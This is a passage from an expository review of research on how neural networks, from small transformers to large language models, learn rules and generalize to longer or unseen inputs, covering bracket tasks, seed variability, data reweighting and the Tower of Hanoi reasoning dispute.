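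They also trained ten networks with different seeds on each algorithmic task. In the table, a network counts as extrapolating if it was right on at least about 90% of inputs of length 101 to 150.

| Task | Extrapolated | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 10 |
| More frequent of two bits | 10 | 10 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 |
| Copy, no repeated symbol | 7 | 7 |
| Copy, no repeated pair of symbols | 10 | 7 |
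| Copy in reverse, no repeated symbol | 8 | 9 |
| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| More frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

This is direct evidence that transformers which extrapolate often contain short programs of the kind the theory assumes. However, a program can be readable without being correct, since the last row includes two networks that failed on long inputs even though a short program describes them well.

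Failure to decompile is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues see it as a sign that a network has no simple algorithm, but the method can also fail for technical reasons. Decompilation worked for brackets with maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not for depth 3, even though the depth-3 network was perfect at every length tested. It failed there because no fixed operation could replace the layer normalization. Depth 3 seems unlikely to require a fundamentally different algorithm.

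A network that fails on long inputs may not follow a simple rule even on short ones. Huang and colleagues checked six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 and poor at lengths 101 to 150. Decompilation became possible for three of them when the program had to match the network only on short inputs. The other three seemed to use a tangled computation even for the short inputs they answered correctly. If such a network has no rule much simpler than its weights, looking for "the wrong rule" in it may be a mistake.

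All ten sorting networks in the decompilation study by Huang and colleagues extrapolated, although each had only one layer and one head, the design that failed in the study by Gatmiry and colleagues. Both kinds of network work in roughly the same way, by looking for the smallest number above the current one. But Huang and colleagues trained on lists of up to 50 numbers from a range of 150, so the average gap between numbers was about 3 at the longest training length, compared with 15 in the other study. Their networks therefore had much more training on crowded lists. They also had wider internal states and position encodings, so the gap may not be the only reason for the different results.

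A short program can thus describe a procedure correctly without determining the input lengths at which it works, because those also depend on how sharply the learned attention scores separate neighbouring numbers. A 90% match on random inputs may miss failures on rare inputs, such as the lists of consecutive numbers that single-stage networks get wrong. The method has so far been applied only to small transformers, each trained on one task.

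### What attention patterns leave out

In the bracket program above, every symbol receives the same attention, and the algorithm lies in what the network does with the resulting averages. Many attempts to interpret transformers begin by plotting which tokens attend to which, but such a plot would be almost useless here.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) show that this is a general problem. They studied strings with several types of bracket, where [()] is correct and [(]) is not. The textbook algorithm keeps a stack of open brackets and checks that each closing bracket matches the one on top. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attended to the latest unmatched opening bracket, which resembles reading the top of a stack.

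Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task at any length with uniform attention. The first layer identifies the type and depth of each bracket. The second adds up the results so that matched brackets cancel and only unmatched ones remain. They also prove that, for a broad class of two-layer transformers, this cancellation is necessary for perfect predictions at every length. But it places few limits on the attention pattern, so many patterns are compatible with a correct solution.

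In practice, training produced many different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers from 40 random starts on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, and all of them predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. They then measured how much the attention patterns differed between networks on the same string. The average squared difference was 2.20 with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for patterns generated at random. When they fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variety therefore seems to come from leaving the first layer unconstrained.

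Single weight matrices are no more reliable as evidence. Wen and colleagues prove that two transformers that compute different functions can share an identical weight matrix if both were made by deleting weights from the same large random network. The proof shows that this is possible, not that training usually produces it, but it means that the algorithm can't be identified from a single matrix alone.

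Attention can still be useful evidence when combined with other tests. Li and colleagues found heads that singled out odd rearrangements, and this finding is convincing because the probes, the patching and the errors all supported the same mechanism. Wen and colleagues do not object to methods that trace a computation through the whole network.

Wen and colleagues' theory is a better guide to length generalization than the attention pictures are. If matched brackets cancel, adding a balanced string such as (()) to the front of an input should not change the predictions for the rest. They measured how far their networks departed from this cancellation and tested them on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Networks that departed further from it generally did worse. When they penalized networks during training for changing their predictions after such an addition, the departures shrank and accuracy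 on the long strings improved.

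## Many models trained on the same data

Gatmiry and colleagues trained several transformers to sort, using the same lists in the same order, yet only some of them could sort much longer lists. Someone who had trained just one might have concluded that transformers learn to sort, or that they don't, and training another with a different seed could have led to the opposite conclusion. Researchers have to train many networks to find out how often training produces a given rule and what makes that more or less likely.

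### What one run leaves out

Small samples leave a wide margin of error. If ten out of ten networks handle longer inputs, the true failure rate could still be 26%, because ten successes in a row would then happen about one time in twenty. With 200 successes out of 200, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 1.5%.

Two designs with similar average scores can also differ widely in how much their results vary between seeds. Goo, Yun and Jung (2026), in *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization*, trained recurrent networks with short-range attention to keep a running total and output its remainder after division by 5. Training sequences had up to 40 numbers and test sequences had 80. The basic design averaged 69.2% over seven seeds, with a standard deviation of 22.4 points. A version that could also attend to its own earlier updates averaged 70.8%,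 with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. A developer who trains only one network therefore runs a much greater risk of a poor result with the basic design. Switching off the correction from this extra attention at test time hardly changed the results, so the attention seems to have helped mainly during learning. Seven seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

Accuracy at the training lengths doesn't show which runs will generalize to longer inputs. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) studies transformers that learned to answer without written steps as the number of steps in the training examples was gradually reduced. Across many seeds, success in-distribution did not guarantee success out-of-distribution.

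Results also depend on when training stops. Cai and colleagues trained networks on sums of up to 16 digits alongside longer partial tasks. Accuracy on the short sums rose quickly and stayed stable, but accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits kept fluctuating, so the same run could look like a success or a failure depending on when they tested it.

### Two clusters in addition and counting

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers of several sizes, with 200 per size on addition and 250 per size on counting from one number to another. For each task, networks of the same size differed only in their random seeds. The addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, with reversed digits and index hints, and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The counting networks trained on counts of up to 30 numbers and then had to count 60. At many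 sizes, accuracy on the longer problems formed two clusters, one high and one low.

The scoring could have produced this pattern by itself, because an answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per digit would get 67% of 40-digit answers right, but a model with 95% would get only 13%. A smooth spread of per-digit accuracy across models might therefore look like two groups.

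To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues used a measure without a threshold. For each test problem, they took the loss on the symbol the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all problems. The addition networks still formed two clusters. In counting, the failed networks were more spread out but still visible as a separate group where failures were common enough.

Larger networks were generally more likely to succeed. The smallest addition networks all failed. Clearly successful ones first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when the number of layers was fixed at six. Above these sizes, the share of successful networks and their accuracy both grew gradually with size, but some addition networks failed even at the largest sizes.

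Gradual changes in the odds of success can look like a sudden jump. Suppose successful networks score 90% and failed ones score zero. If the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%, the average score rises only from 36% to 54%, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90%. Someone who trains one network at each size will probably see that jump.

Variation between seeds matters for the dispute over abilities that seem to appear abruptly when large language models reach a certain size. Researchers usually test only one model at each size. When Zhao and colleagues plotted performance against size for their own networks, one seed at a time, some seeds showed a sudden jump and others a steady rise, even though the data and training settings were the same. Chance differences between seeds may also partly explain why a small addition network trained by Zhou, Alon and colleagues beat a much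 larger one.

As four-layer counting networks became wider, their average accuracy on long counts first fell and then rose again. The successful networks kept improving with width, so the average fell because a smaller share of networks succeeded. One-layer networks counted almost perfectly at the training lengths, but all of them failed at length 60, regardless of width, compared with only about a quarter of two-layer networks.

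Zhao and colleagues looked for the same pattern in pretrained language models. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. With 10% multiple-choice data, 80 versions of the smaller model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned the answer format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model consistently scored around or above that level. The loss on the test questions also formed clusters, whereas the loss on the training text varied smoothly. These versions shared most of their pretrained weights, so the experiment can't show how much language models trained from scratch would vary.

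### A training set that fits two bracket rules

An addition network that fails at 40 digits may have learned a wrong rule or may be executing the right one badly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied the choice of rule without making the inputs longer. (This is a different group from Li, Guo and Andreas, who studied how language models track the order of objects.)

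Their networks had to accept or reject strings of brackets. Half of the training strings were properly nested, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers left out every string that had equal numbers but was not properly nested. A network could therefore get every training string right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts.

The string)( separates these rules. It has two brackets of each kind, so a network that compares counts accepts it. But its depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0, because the third bracket closes something that was never open, so a network that checks nesting rejects it. A third rule, which accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket, also turned out to matter:

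| String | In the training data? | Equal numbers | Properly nested | Starts with "(" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| ((() | yes | reject | reject | accept |
| )))( | yes | reject | reject | reject |
|)( | no | accept | reject | accept |
| )( | no | accept | reject | reject |

The first-symbol rule also accepts )(, so a string like )( is needed to distinguish it from the equal-numbers rule. Unlike the other two, the first-symbol rule makes mistakes on the training strings.

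The test set contained 1,000 strings of the kind missing from training. Training and test strings both had between 2 and 40 brackets, so the test included no unfamiliar positions and attention was spread over no more symbols than in training. If a network accepts )( under these conditions, the length of the input can't be the reason.

Li and colleagues scored each network by the share of test strings it rejected. A network that checks nesting should score 100%, and one that compares counts should score 0%. The first-symbol rule scores about 55%. Of all strings with ten brackets of each kind, half start with a closing bracket, and one in eleven is properly nested. Removing the nested strings leaves 10/11 of the total, so the share of remaining strings that start with a closing bracket is 1/2 divided by 10/11, or 55%.

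### Depth, weight decay and chance

The population had 270 transformers, each with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and one of three levels of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. Each combination of settings had 15 networks, one for each pairing of five sets of starting weights with three orders of the training data. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the training type.

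On the test strings they behaved very differently:

| Layers | Networks | Accept every test string | Follow the first-symbol rule | Reject at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Li and colleagues grouped the networks by their answers to individual test strings and found three clusters, one for each rule. They take this as evidence that networks adopt a single rule instead of blending several. The evidence is stronger for the equal-numbers rule than for the nesting rule. 66 networks accepted every test string, as the equal-numbers rule does, but only three rejected every one, as the nesting rule does, and many two- and three-layer networks fell in between. A typical network in the nesting cluster therefore only approximates the nesting rule, and its remaining errors may come from applying the rule imprecisely.

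Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer networks never learned the nested rule. Two-layer networks showed the strongest tendency towards it, and three-layer networks varied the most, so the tendency did not increase steadily with depth. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

Weight decay pushed one- and three-layer networks towards the equal-numbers rule but two-layer networks towards the nesting rule. A single extra layer changed which rule it favoured, although people often expect weight decay to favour "the simpler rule". This fits the evidence from RASP-L that simplicity depends on the machine.

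All 18 first-symbol networks had one layer and no weight decay. The first-symbol rule gets only about 75% of the training-type strings right, but these networks got at least 99% right, so they must have used something better on familiar strings and fallen back on the first symbol elsewhere. Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic is a leftover from early training, when it was useful, and that weight decay normally removes such leftovers. In support of this, many one-layer networks that ended up comparing counts seemed to pass through a first-symbol phase. There is no single answer to which rule a first-symbol network learned, because it follows different rules on familiar and new strings.

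Even with identical settings, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often moved a network's score by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme case by more than 90. The two sources of randomness had about equal influence.

Recurrent networks differed less from one another. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same population, found that LSTMs consistently learned the nested rule. According to the later study, every LSTM rejected more than 60% of the test strings. So the architecture can nearly determine which rule a network learns when the training data fit more than one, although a 60% rejection rate is still far from exact nesting.

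Networks that compared counts usually settled on that rule by the time they had mastered the training strings, but networks that checked nesting often settled on theirs long afterwards. A developer who stopped training once accuracy on familiar strings was near perfect would therefore have obtained fewer networks that check nesting.

### Attention that predicts the rule

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could predict which rule a network would follow on the test strings by examining its internals as it processed strings like those in training. Each network outputs its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so they measured how strongly each head attended from that marker to every bracket.

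They looked for heads that distinguish violations, which are positions where more brackets have closed than opened. In the string `)))(`, every position is a violation, while in `()))((` only the third to fifth are. A head qualified if one threshold separated its attention on violations from its attention on other positions, whether violations received more or less, in at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds of position.

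No one-layer network had such a head. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the test strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected more than half of the strings had no such head. This is unsurprising, because Wen and colleagues had already proved that a transformer can check nesting with completely uniform attention.

A fair test of a predictor uses networks that played no part in building it. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nested network above a randomly chosen non-nested one, where guessing gives 0.5. The first column of scores is for predictors built using other networks with the same depth and weight decay as the test networks, and the second is for predictors built without any such networks.

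| Information used | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of its attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already trained many networks with the same settings, those settings are the best predictor of how another such network will generalize, and there is little need to examine its internals. For a new combination of settings, they are almost useless, but attention still helps predict generalization. Prediction is more useful in this second case, because a developer with a new design has no earlier networks to compare it with.

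An attention head can predict a network's behaviour without causing it. To test whether the heads had a causal role, the researchers forced all attention in a network to be uniform, which removes any violation tracking but leaves the rest of the network intact. They compared heads that always favour violations with heads that favour them only if the string ends on a violation, and otherwise favour positions without violations. Both types were more common in networks that checked nesting. But making attention uniform lowered the nested score of networks with the first type and raised it in networks with the second, so the second type had apparently been lowering the score.

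This result holds when the researchers classify heads by how the heads behave on the test strings. When they classify heads by behaviour on training-type strings instead, uniform attention tends to lower the score for both types. A quarter of the heads of the second type switched to favouring violations on the test strings, so a head's role on familiar inputs is an unreliable guide to its role on new ones.

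Removing a mechanism and testing the network only on familiar inputs could also be misleading. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on training-type strings by only 0.6% on average, even in a population where it had large effects on the test strings. Researchers who tested only familiar strings might have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks contain backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on others.

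They found a similar predictor in 79 small language models that turned English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main verb's auxiliary. The two rules differ on a sentence like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Models with an early attention head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary were more likely to form such questions correctly, and this predictor had a ranking score of 0.76 on held-out models. Making those heads' attention uniform changed almost nothing.

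In both tasks, the attention patterns are better evidence of which rule a network will follow than of how it carries out the rule. Li and colleagues argue that predicting behaviour on unseen inputs is worthwhile in itself. But they could confirm their predictions only because they had hundreds of networks and a rule that gives the right answer for every test string, and researchers studying a large model usually have neither.

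### Tipping the choice through the data

Gatmiry and colleagues influenced which rule their sorting networks learned by scaling the starting weights. Changing the training data can also influence which rule a network learns, even when both rules still fit every training example.

Zhao and colleagues showed this with the same question-forming task, using 80 seeds for each condition. The example questions were always ambiguous, but the models also trained on copying statements, some with a clause in the middle, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", and others with a clause at the end. When the share with a clause in the middle reached 10%, average accuracy on the unambiguous test questions jumped from near zero to about 80%. The models still formed two groups, and some followed the first-auxiliary rule even when all the copied statements had a clause in the middle. Copying statements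 of this kind evidently made models more likely to learn the correct rule, even though no training example demonstrated it.

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026), researchers at Timaeus, tried to calculate in advance which training examples would influence which solution a model learns. They tested their method on the bracket task of Li and colleagues. The method relies on the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set for a solution to work.

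If a network has a single weight *w* and its loss is *w*², the weights with a loss below ε form an interval of width 2√ε. Halving ε divides this width by 2^(1/2), and the coefficient is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, it is flatter near its minimum, so halving ε divides the width by only 2^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. Adding a second weight that has no effect on the loss leaves the coefficient unchanged. Solutions that leave many weights free to vary therefore have low coefficients, and in this sense they are simple.

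In Bayesian statistics, simple solutions have an advantage because they occupy more of the space of possible weights. If two solutions fit *n* examples equally well and their coefficients differ by *d*, the odds for the simpler one are roughly *nᵈ* to 1. For 200,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, that is about 450 to 1. Gradient descent doesn't draw networks according to these odds, and Wang and Murfet treat the connection between the two as a hypothesis. Ordinary training on the bracket data produces a mixture of rules, which we would not expect from such lopsided odds unless the coefficients were very close.

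### Two kinds of near miss

Wang and Murfet measured how extra weight on each of 1,024 training strings would change the coefficient of networks that checked nesting and of networks that compared counts. The strings whose effects differed most between the two groups included two recognizable kinds. "Almost nested" strings are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in (()))). "Almost equal" strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their depth is below zero at least as often as above it, as in )))(.

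Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding more of them leaves the training set as ambiguous as before. But the two rules aren't equally easy to apply to them. An almost nested string has violations only at its last two positions, so a network that looks for violations has very little to find. An almost equal string has many violations, but its counts differ by only two.

For one new training set, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 incorrect strings with two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones. For another, they added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings, which then made up most of the incorrect strings. They trained 100 networks on each set, using ten seeds and ten orders of the data, and tested them on strings with equal numbers but improper nesting.

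| Training data | Mean accuracy under the nested rule |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

When the training data included more almost nested strings, all 100 networks ended up comparing counts. When it included more almost equal strings, the distribution shifted towards nesting, but far from completely. Almost nested strings are rarer, which may explain part of the difference. Among 100,000 randomly generated strings, about 500 are almost nested and about 3,700 are almost equal, so the original data already gave the networks some practice with almost equal strings.

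The first intervention worked as planned. In 15 networks from the original population, the new data raised the coefficient for networks that checked nesting and left it nearly unchanged for those that compared counts. The second shifted the relative advantage in the intended direction, but not in the way Wang and Murfet had expected. They had expected the almost equal strings to make comparing counts more complex. Instead, the coefficient fell for every network, and most for those that checked nesting. They suggest that their calculation, which is exact only for tiny changes to the data, may have failed because the actual changes were large.

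The result is therefore strong evidence that researchers don't need unambiguous labels to control which rule a network learns, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the selection. It also required comparing networks that had already learned each rule. Wang and Murfet suggest that goal misgeneralization may arise because a wrong goal is simpler in the same sense, and that similar changes to the data could discourage it, but they have not tested this.

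### Varied gaps and the induction head

Variety in the training data can also affect which solution a network learns. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a trigger symbol appears twice and the network must copy whatever followed it the first time. An attention head that does this by finding the earlier occurrence is called an induction head. This mechanism resembles the lookup that Jelassi and colleagues described for copying strings.

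In every training sequence, the number of irrelevant symbols before the first trigger equalled the number between the copied symbol and the second trigger. For example, with T as the trigger, the answer to "b d c T k a f e T" is k. The second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. In general, if the second trigger is at position n, the answer is at position (n + 1)/2, so a network can find it without looking for the first trigger. On "b T k d c a f e T", this positional shortcut gives c, while an induction head still gives k.

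Kawata and colleagues prove that the mixture of training lengths decides between the two mechanisms in a simplified one-layer transformer. Suppose a proportion *q*ₗ of the sequences has *l* irrelevant symbols in each gap. The deciding quantity is

*R* = (largest value of *q*ₗ/*l*) / (sum of all values of *q*ₗ/*l*).

The positional shortcut requires a separate link for each gap length, such as from position 9 to position 5, so varied gaps split the training signal among several links. The induction head uses the same link at every length, so the signal from all the gaps adds up on that link. *R* compares the signal for the strongest positional link with the induction head's total. It is 1 when all gaps have the same length, 0.27 when they are spread evenly from 3 to 8, and 0.18 when they are spread evenly from 3 to 15.

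The network learns the induction head and handles unequal gaps when *R* is low enough, but fails on some of them when *R* is too high. The threshold is lower when there are more possible trigger symbols, because the induction head's signal is then split among them. Longer gaps reduce *R*, which is 0.27 for the six lengths from 3 to 8 and 0.20 for the six from 10 to 15, but longer sequences take more compute to process. The mixture that reaches a threshold of one divided by the number of triggers with the least compute uses gap lengths up to that number, with longer gaps proportionally more common.

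Variety plays a different role here than in the RASP-L conjecture. When Zhou and colleagues added more sums with long carry chains, the shorter, wrong program no longer fitted the data. In this copying task, the positional shortcut fits every training sequence however varied the gaps are, and more variety only makes the shortcut harder to learn than the alternative.

The proof covers a network that takes one large training step for each of its two weight matrices and receives the previous symbol as part of its input. Kawata and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer transformer with a standard method. More varied gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps, but the transition was less sharp.

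Wang and Murfet changed how induction heads formed in a small language model by reweighting individual tokens in the training loss. They trained four models for each weighting. When they gave no weight to the tokens most closely associated with repeated patterns, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. When they gave those tokens four times the usual weight, the heads formed earlier, and models often had three instead of one or two. Identifying which tokens to reweight took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

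### From brackets to a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores a language model's responses so that developers can train the language model towards responses people prefer. Reward models often favour long or elaborately formatted responses, because these features are common among the preferred responses in their training data.

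The researchers reweighted 74,508 pairs of responses and retrained the model. On comparisons where the better response was shorter or plainer than the worse one, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five seeds. Random guessing would give 50%. On comparisons where the better response was longer or more elaborate, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

A much larger side effect appeared on safety-related requests that a model should answer, where the better response is often a full answer and the worse one a short refusal. When the better response was also longer or more elaborate, accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and confirmed this with a further experiment.

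This is a looser test than the bracket task. The calculation gave 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs, so they changed some labels as well as how much each pair counted. They also used the same benchmark to choose the weights and to measure the improvement. Still, the weights they calculated for this model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the weights reflected something about the data and not just one network.

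## Large language models on long tasks

Most of the networks described so far learned one narrow task from data that researchers generated, so the researchers knew which lengths the networks had seen. Companies train large language models on enormous collections of text and rarely publish the contents. Researchers can still check a model's answer to a puzzle that has an exact solution, but they can usually only guess whether the puzzle is longer than those in the training data.

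### Shortest paths on grid maps

A small language model with known training data provides a baseline. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained eight-layer transformers from scratch to find shortest paths on grid maps with missing connections. The networks first trained on ten million random walks across all the maps, including those reserved for testing. This taught them which places are neighbours. After this stage, they could write valid routes to a destination, but never a shortest one.

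The networks then trained on shortest paths of up to 20 steps on a single map with 2,000 places. Given a start and a destination, they had to write the whole route as compass directions, without intermediate reasoning. On new maps, where they had never seen a shortest path, they found one more than 90% of the time if it had no more than 20 steps. But when the training examples covered only 4% of the places on the training map, success on new maps stayed below 30%.

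Accuracy fell steeply on paths of more than 20 steps, about equally on the training map and on new maps. The random walks averaged about 130 tokens, so unfamiliar positions are unlikely to be the main cause. Tong and colleagues then split each long path into two parts of at most 20 steps and gave the network each part as a separate question.

| | 21 to 30 steps | 31 to 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
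| Both parts correct when asked separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole path correct, if both parts are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

Success on whole paths would have dropped by about 4 points between the two columns if only the parts had become harder, and by about 19 if only combining them had. Tong and colleagues call the problem with combining parts "recursive instability", meaning that the network cannot reliably keep applying a rule it has learned.

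The test may not fully support that name. When the network answers the two parts separately, its destination is never more than 20 steps away, but on the whole path the destination starts farther away than in any training example. Tong and colleagues could read the remaining distance from the network's internal states with up to 86% accuracy, but they tested this only for distances up to 20. If the network relies on that estimate, it may go wrong on its first few moves, before it has repeated anything many times. Knowing where on the long paths the errors begin would help distinguish the two explanations.

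Accuracy at 30 steps rose to nearly 90% when paths of 32 or 34 steps made up about 1% of the training data. Paths of 22 or 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and paths of 80 steps made accuracy worse. The improvement from adding 32- or 34-step paths is not length generalization, because 30 steps is then within the training range.

Tong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the network generates its own paths and receives a reward of 1 for a shortest path and 0 for anything else. Ordinary training on example paths improved accuracy on long paths at first, then reduced it as the network overfitted. Reinforcement learning stayed stable for about 20 passes through the data but never beat the best result of ordinary training. It used the same training questions, so the network was never rewarded for solving longer ones.

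Generating ten paths and keeping the shortest raised accuracy, but accuracy still declined with length. Even with ten attempts, the networks trained by reinforcement learning only matched what the others achieved with one. Tong and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had made the generated paths less varied, leaving fewer good alternatives to choose from.

These networks were small and had to answer directly. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) studied a related case with chain of thought, using maps of up to 6 × 6 squares to train language models that accept images. Maps with longer solutions remained difficult, but writing out intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on them.

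### How small errors become a collapse

If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p* and its errors are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *pⁿ*. Even at 99.9% accuracy per step, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

The effect is especially strong in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for three levels of accuracy per move.

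| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

With 99% accuracy per move, three extra disks reduce the success rate from 73% to 8%, although the procedure and the error rate per move stay the same. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, this would look like a sudden loss of ability, so a collapse alone does not show that a model has learned a wrong rule. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, every step is equally hard and the model never corrects a mistake. Real models can violate all of these assumptions.

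### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) used four puzzles to test reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, all since superseded. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving an actor with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there.

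On small puzzles, ordinary language models did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to nearly zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they were allowed to write more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain complexity.

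In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. One objection was that models may run out of room for the answer or cut it short to save space. Someone who repeated the Tower of Hanoi test had found outputs that broke off with a remark about not making the answer too long.

The output limit cannot explain the collapse. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. The list of moves would not exceed the limit until 13 disks. A corrected version of the reply acknowledges that the collapse came well before that and suggests that the models stopped too soon. But in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came around move 40 or 50. Stopping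 too soon would leave the list incomplete, but it would not explain a wrong move within it.

Accumulated errors explain the Tower of Hanoi results better. A first mistake near move 50 or 100 corresponds to an error rate of one or two percent per move, which makes a ten-disk puzzle practically impossible to solve. Shojaee and colleagues object that a model sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten. At a constant error rate of 1%, however, about 39% of attempts contain an error by move 50 and 37% get past move 100 without one, so isolated cases like these are expected. If errors consistently came earlier in larger puzzles, that would be evidence against a constant error rate. Accumulated errors also don't explain the drop in the amount of reasoning.

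Shojaee and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so that it always chose the most likely next token. It still collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with sampling. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause, but the model can still make mistakes without sampling.

The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, so the original test had marked models wrong on impossible puzzles. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticizes including these puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues removed them and pointed out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Accumulated errors probably do not explain those failures, since 99% accuracy per move would still give about 90% success. The researchers suggest that the web contains few examples of the larger river puzzles. Without access to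 the training data, they cannot check this or determine which puzzle sizes were new to the models.

### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate the accuracy precisely. The models could write down a procedure that works for any number of disks, but they may have recalled it, since it is a standard programming exercise. A computer running the program, not the model, would also carry out the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that allowing tools would not show whether a model can carry out the steps itself. A model could pass one test and fail the other, because they measure different abilities.

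Shojaee and colleagues were surprised that giving the models the algorithm did not delay the collapse. For the Tower of Hanoi, we would expect this if the models already knew the algorithm but failed to execute it. The result for the checkers puzzle is harder to interpret because the algorithm supplied was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution.

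Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested language models on a task that didn't require them to find a solution. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. For example, if "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both words is 7. The model had all the knowledge it needed, and each word determined the next step.

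If a model has constant accuracy *p* per step and does not correct its own errors, it can complete about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. A small gain in single-step accuracy can therefore make a large difference on long tasks.

However, the models' accuracy per step did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B, the best open model in one experiment, was almost perfect on the first step, but by step 15 its chance of having made no mistakes had fallen below 50%. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would not have happened until step 69.

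Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. They edited the model's previous answers in the conversation to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They scored only the latest update, so an incorrect earlier total did not automatically make that update wrong. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100, while smaller ones had lost accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, the large models lost accuracy too.

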